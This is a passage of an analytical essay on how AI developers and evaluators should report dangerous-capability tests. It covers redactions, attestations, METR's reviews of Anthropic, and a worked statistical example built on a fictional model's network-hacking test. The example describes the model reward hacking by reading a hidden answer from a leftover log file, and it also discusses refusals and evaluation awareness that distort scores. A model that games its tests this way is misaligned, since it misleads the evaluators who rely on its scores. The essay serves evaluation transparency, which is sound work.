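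Developers can also withhold information temporarily. The Forum suggests that evaluators could share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A report could give the date when the developer will reconsider each withheld item.

The Forum's tiers mainly address danger and work less well for commercial secrets. Its trusted networks include other AI developers, who may need to know about a biological threat but are competitors to whom a company would be especially reluctant to show its training methods. A parliamentary committee does not compete with the company, so the commercial objection to showing it the same material is much weaker. The report should therefore specify whether each item was withheld because of concerns about misuse, competition, privacy or security, since each concern justifies keeping the information from different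 people.

### Marking what is missing

Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text from its pilot risk report either because publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse or because it would reveal commercial information without enough public benefit. METR and an internal team could read all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a good arrangement because the reviewers could assess the decisions to withhold text as well as the report's argument.

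Anthropic's February 2026 report has a less helpful example in its table of contents, where one item is labeled only "Appendix redacted". Readers can see that something is missing, but a few words about its subject would help them judge whether the omission matters.

Evidence can also be missing from a report that has no redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, although Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redaction. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Developers should therefore disclose important evidence they never put in the report, as well as passages they removed.

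An attestation can partly make up for such gaps. It should state what kind of withheld information the reviewer saw, whether the conclusion depends on that information, whether it makes the risk look higher or lower, and whether the reviewer agrees with the reason for withholding it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a short but useful attestation that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore judge most of METR's argument from the public evidence.

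### How access limits an attestation

Reviewers can attest only to what they were able to examine. METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 included reviews with very different levels of access:

| Work by METR | What it could examine | What it could attest | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days of model access | Its own test results, and whether Anthropic's information was consistent with them | Whether Anthropic's scores and answers were complete and correct |
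| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Whether the conclusion followed from the evidence described | Whether that evidence was accurate |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over eleven weeks | What the data showed, and how staff explained them | How the unreleased models performed in METR's own hands, since it did not ask to try them |

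A reader who knew only that METR had "reviewed" each subject could easily give all three the same weight.

Evaluators can sometimes fill gaps in their information by asking the developer precise questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI completed for GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR still had to trust OpenAI, but a false answer to a specific question is easier to expose later than a vague assurance.

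Evaluators' access is also growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, cautions in the same article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

A report should also disclose who paid for the evaluation, who controlled the analysis and who could change or block publication, so that readers can judge the evaluator's independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR was not paid for its Mythos 5.1 evaluation or its November assessment. For the November assessment, Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Even an unpaid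 evaluator may soften its criticism if it hopes for access to the next model.

Anthropic's power over METR's text varied. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final wording. For the October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions, and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

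A veto is the most worrying of these powers because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks. If a company commissioned five reviews and published only the three favourable ones, the public record could be badly skewed even if each review was honest. Developers could reduce this problem by announcing each review when it begins, so that outsiders notice if one is never published.

### METR's November 2026 reviews of Anthropic

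METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how far an attestation can replace evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, training metrics and forecasts. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

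METR quotes Anthropic's description of the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that METR did not endorse this reasoning and said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The public evidence alone supports a weaker conclusion than METR's. It suggests that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, the change could be slight or dramatic. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is even harder for outsiders to check.

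In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, since METR found much of the redacted evidence more informative. But METR also warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so not all of it necessarily pointed to faster progress.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White declined to provide the unredacted report, describing the information as highly commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and said that Anthropic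 broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

Byrne (2026) answered the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that there is a case for keeping commercial secrets out of a publication but arguing that a company can still show them to a committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

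Anthropic has a good argument against publication, because evidence that helped competitors move faster could worsen the problem METR was investigating. The argument is much weaker against confidential disclosure to a committee that does not build AI models. The main remaining danger is a leak, which Anthropic could make less likely by letting members read the report in a secure room without taking copies. The committee cannot easily get the information elsewhere. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that empirical evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

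METR also criticised how Anthropic had described the acceleration in August. In the public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this as Anthropic's belief. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

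In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

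Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because its best estimate was below 2, but it was misleading because it presented an estimate very close to 2 as a firm statement that the company had not reached 2. Commercial secrecy does not easily explain why Anthropic left out the uncertainty, since admitting that the factor might exceed 2 would have revealed no training method. When a developer writes public and private versions of a report, it should express the same confidence in both, and a reviewer who has read both should confirm that it did.

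### Burden, legal exposure and superficial compliance

Recording the model version, settings, budget and number of runs takes far less time than a deep outside review, because evaluators need this information to run the test anyway. Reconstructing it months later would take much longer. Developers, especially small ones, may object that detailed reporting takes too much time, and this objection is strongest for deep outside reviews. METR's November assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks of its own staff's time, plus the time Anthropic's staff spent answering questions. Such reviews make sense for the most capable models and the most consequential claims.

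Disclosing a weakness can also expose a developer to legal claims. If a developer admits that its monitoring misses 14% of a certain kind of attack, and someone later uses that attack, a claimant can show that the developer knew. Lawyers may therefore prefer a vague sentence, but vagueness is also risky where the law prohibits misleading statements, as California's does. A dated statement that gives the evidence and its limits should be easier to defend than a broad assurance that turns out to be wrong. Because the most candid developers might otherwise face the greatest legal risk, legislators could also limit the use of good-faith disclosures in court while leaving companies liable for the harm itself.

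Candour can at least improve a company's reputation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found some of the August disclosures alarming but came away with a moderately more positive view of Anthropic, partly because it had revealed mistakes it did not have to disclose. This is only one commentator's reaction, and it assumed that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst.

A developer could also comply with every requirement and reveal very little, by putting a generic sentence under each heading or burying an important weakness in a document of nearly 200 pages. Specific requirements make this harder, but someone still has to compare the report with the underlying records. In the February review, Anthropic would have passed a check that only required it to describe its staff survey. METR found the miscounted answer because it examined how Anthropic had summarised the responses.

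## A worked example: one disclosure written out and judged

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence about its new model: "Heron 3 succeeded in 30% of attempts on our network hacking test, below our threshold of 40%." The model, test and results are fictional. The sentence is accurate, but most readers would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The evaluators want to know whether Heron 3 could break into small, poorly defended company networks for criminals with little hacking skill. Their test has 40 tasks. In each, the model gets five attempts, of up to 5 million tokens each, to retrieve a hidden string from a closed network of three computers. The evaluators believe these networks are easier to break into than real ones, so a model with this ability should succeed in at least 40% of attempts. Before the test, they wrote to an outside body that they would rule the ability out only if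 the whole 95% confidence interval for the success rate was below 40%.

### The same 60 successes, three intervals

Heron 3 succeeded in 60 of 200 attempts. If the evaluators treat these as 200 independent results, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points and the interval runs from about 24% to 36%. Under their own rule, they could announce that the model lacks the ability. The results for each task show why that would be a mistake:

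| Successes in five attempts | Number of tasks | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 45 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| All tasks | 40 | 60 |

On 29 of the 40 tasks, all five attempts had the same result, so the evaluators should not pool the attempts, which Miller warns against. When they treat each task's success rate as a single observation, the standard error doubles to 6.4 points and the interval widens to about 17% to 43%, so they can no longer rule the ability out.

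The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 41%, which is still too high. The developer could reasonably argue that a one-sided limit is fairer, because only the upper limit matters for a rule-out.

A third interval, from about 27% to 33%, describes how well the model would do if it attempted these same 40 tasks again, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. The 24% to 36% interval is therefore too wide for these 40 networks and too narrow for networks like them. The claim is about other networks, so the report should use 17% to 43%.

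Even those limits are approximate, because they come from the usual formula, which Bowyer and colleagues advise against for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. AISI instead resamples the tasks in its own hacking tests, and the runs within each task, 1,000 times and measures how much the result varies. That method would give about 18% to 43% for Heron 3, so either method supports the same conclusion.

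### What an attacker could do with more attempts

Heron 3 solved half the tasks at least once. For an attacker who can keep trying, that figure may matter more than the 30%.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They also made five attempts at each task, but counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two succeeded, to exclude lucky results. Heron 3 would reach 11 tasks by this standard, or 27.5%. The rule is sensible for tracking progress from one model to the next, but a poor basis for a rule-out, because one lucky success is enough for a break-in.

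The model may also be able to solve the 20 unsolved tasks. On the 31 tasks it failed at least once, it succeeded in 15 of 155 attempts, or about 10%. If its chance of success were exactly 10% on each attempt, we would expect about 18 tasks with no successes, 10 with one, and two or three with more. The actual numbers were 20, nine and two. With 20 attempts at each task, such a model would solve about 27 of the 31 at least once.

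Some of the 20 tasks may also be impossible for Heron 3, and five attempts are too few to tell. A reader can see this problem only if the report gives the result for each task.

### Refusals and shortcuts

The evaluators next disclose that 20 of the failures were refusals. Heron 3 refused all five attempts at four of the tasks it never solved. Excluding the refusals raises the score from 30% to 33%, but neither figure measures how the model would do on those four tasks. If it had solved them every time, the score would have been 40%, which is at the threshold even before allowing for uncertainty.

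Refusals can affect a real result much more. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on a set of hacking challenges called Cybench. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11, so it scored 9.4% with refusals counted as failures and would have scored 100% if they were excluded. The 100% would be misleading too, because the run cost only $1.55, compared with $42.47 for GPT-5.5, which suggests that the 11 successes were on easy challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* reports refusals in a separate column, so readers can see that the 9.4% is a poor measure of the model's ability.

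Counting refusals as failures is right for some claims. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests whether models can simulate environments, and a simulator that refuses to respond is useless. On this benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 coding items but only 11 of 334 items about games, so excluding refusals would change the mix of tasks as well as their number.

The evaluators also find that 10 of Heron 3's successes came from reward hacking. On two of the nine tasks it always solved, it read the hidden string from a log file that they had accidentally left on the first computer. Disqualifying those successes is a separate adjustment that lowers the score from 30% to 25%.

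With this adjustment, the interval across tasks would run from about 13% to 37%, which would reverse the conclusion again, and the evaluators could rule out the ability by their own criterion. But Heron 3 might have broken into those two networks even without the file, so the evaluators should remove it and repeat the 10 attempts before relying on the lower figure.

### Ten times the budget

Finally, the evaluators raise the limit from 5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, change nothing else, and repeat all 200 attempts. Heron 3 now succeeds in 100 of them, or 50%. It had reached 44% by 25 million tokens, so doubling that to 50 million added 6 percentage points.

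McFadyen and colleagues have a simple measure of whether a score is still rising at the limit:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and they call growth below 1 point weak. Heron 3's result is 6 / 0.301, or about 20 points. This would not be unusual for a hacking test, since all ten models in McFadyen and colleagues' data on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

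A larger budget would probably raise Heron 3's score, so 50% is a lower bound on what it can do with this setup. It is not a statistical lower bound, because the model may have been lucky in this run. The leftover log file may also have inflated the score, but even if all 10 attempts at the two affected tasks succeeded by reading the file, disqualifying them would leave 45%.

Ruling out a capability requires evidence that the model's ability is below some level, which a lower bound cannot provide. The original 30% had the same weakness, but readers could not tell. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested could finish a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. Some of Heron 3's failures at 5 million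 tokens may likewise have happened only because the run ended too early.

The 40% threshold came from a judgement about how often a dangerous model would succeed, so it should hold for any token budget the criminals could afford. The developer could object that it set the threshold for a test with 5 million tokens, and that any model scores higher with more. That would be a good objection if the threshold had come from older models' scores at that budget. In AISI's hacking tests, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. At that price, Heron 3 would cost about $20 per successful break-in, and the developer's whole rerun would cost about $2,000.

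The rerun does not prove that the model is dangerous either, because the test networks are easier than real ones. The developer should run a harder test and treat the model as if it had the ability until it has the results.

### The finished disclosure

This is how the developer could report the test in about 300 words:

> *Claim.* We tested whether Heron 3 can break into small company networks without human help. We cannot rule this out, so we apply the safeguards we require for models that can do this. *System.* We tested the October 14 snapshot, which is identical to the released model, with high reasoning, refusal training on and external filters off. The harness provides a command line and condenses long records. *Budget.* Each attempt could use up to 5 million tokens, or 50 million in a rerun that cost $10 per attempt on average. *Autonomy.* The model could run any command on three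 computers, without internet access, hints, approvals or memory between attempts. Logs show no outside contact. *Realism.* The networks have no defenders, which raises the score. The lack of internet access lowers it. *Scoring.* A program checks for a hidden string. The model succeeded in 60 of 200 attempts (30%). It refused 20, which we count as failures; excluding them gives 33%. In 10 successes, it found the string in a file we left behind by mistake; counting these as failures gives 25%. Staff read every successful transcript. *Repeatability.* We ran 40 tasks five times each. The model solved nine tasks all five times, two tasks three times, nine tasks once and 20 tasks never. The 95% interval across tasks is 17% to 43%. Before the test, we told an outside body that we would rule out the ability only if the whole interval was below 40%. *Product differences.* The product adds hacking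 filters, but also internet access and teams of agents, which we did not test. *Limitations.* In the rerun, the score reached 50% and was still rising, so 50% is a lower bound for this setup. We do not know how the model would do on the four tasks it refused. By January 31, we will publish results for a version without refusal training, with the file removed.

A reader can recalculate the interval from this text and reach a different conclusion about the refusals or the shortcuts. The disclosure also shows that the developer should have used a version of Heron 3 without refusal training from the start, because it wanted to know what the model could do.

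Some omissions are acceptable if the information appears elsewhere in the model report. Under the reporting template by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer can give some details once, such as threat models, standard elicitation methods and disagreements, but should repeat others for each test. A sample task and a human baseline belong with the test, and this disclosure has neither. The most useful addition would be the time experts need for each task. If the 20 unsolved tasks were the longest, a short budget would be a likely explanation for the failures.

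An outside evaluator would need to add a sentence about its independence. METR (2026) opens its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR adds that the review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A checklist for any model report

Readers can use this checklist to judge a report, and developers can use it before publishing one. A warning sign justifies a question but doesn't prove that anyone is hiding something. For a claim that a model lacks an ability, the rows on refusals, elicitation, budget and uncertainty matter most. For a claim about safeguards, the first things to check are the system and the product.

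| Item | Question to ask | Adequate answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What is the result evidence for, and who could cause the harm? | A capability, comparison, safeguard or behaviour claim, tied to a threat model | "We evaluated cyber risk" |
| Tasks | How many were there, and how did evaluators choose them? | The number, the selection method and a representative example | A percentage without the number of tasks |
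| Threshold | What result would have changed the conclusion? | A score and a decision rule, sent to an outsider before the test | A threshold that first appears beside the result |
| Baseline | Is the score high or low compared with people? | The participants' number, qualifications, time and scores | "Expert level", or comparisons only with earlier models |
| System | Which version did evaluators test, with which settings and safeguards? | A dated snapshot and its differences from the release | Only a product name |
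| Refusals | How often did the model refuse? | The number, the tasks affected and the score with and without them | A low score and no refusal count |
| Elicitation | How hard did evaluators try to get the best performance? | The harness, tools, hours of work and resulting gain | "State-of-the-art elicitation" |
| Budget | Was the score still rising at the limit? | Scores at several budgets, with costs | A single budget, or none |
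| Autonomy | What could the model do, and how much help did it get? | Permitted and actual actions, with hints and approvals counted | "Autonomous" with no further detail |
| Realism | How did the test differ from real use? | Each important gap and whether it raises or lowers the score | "A realistic environment" |
| Evaluation awareness | Did the model suspect a test? | The method, the rate and separate results for runs with and without signs | "No evidence of awareness" and no method |
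| Scoring | Are the passes and failures genuine? | Checks for shortcuts, contamination and broken tasks, with scores before and after corrections | Only a corrected score |
| Uncertainty | How different might the score be on similar tasks? | An interval across tasks, with each task's result | An interval that treats repeat attempts as new tasks |
| Repeatability | Could anyone else check the result? | A stored snapshot, complete settings, and logs open to a reviewer | Private tasks, a withdrawn model and no outside access |
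| Product | What do users get that the test lacked, and the reverse? | Filters, tools, permissions and usage limits for each version on sale | One description for several products |
| Limitations | Which gap could change the conclusion? | Its direction, its likely size and a date for resolving it | Caveats that would fit any test |
| Review | Who disagreed, and what did the developer withhold? | The dissenting view, the reason for each omission and an attestation | "External experts reviewed the model" |
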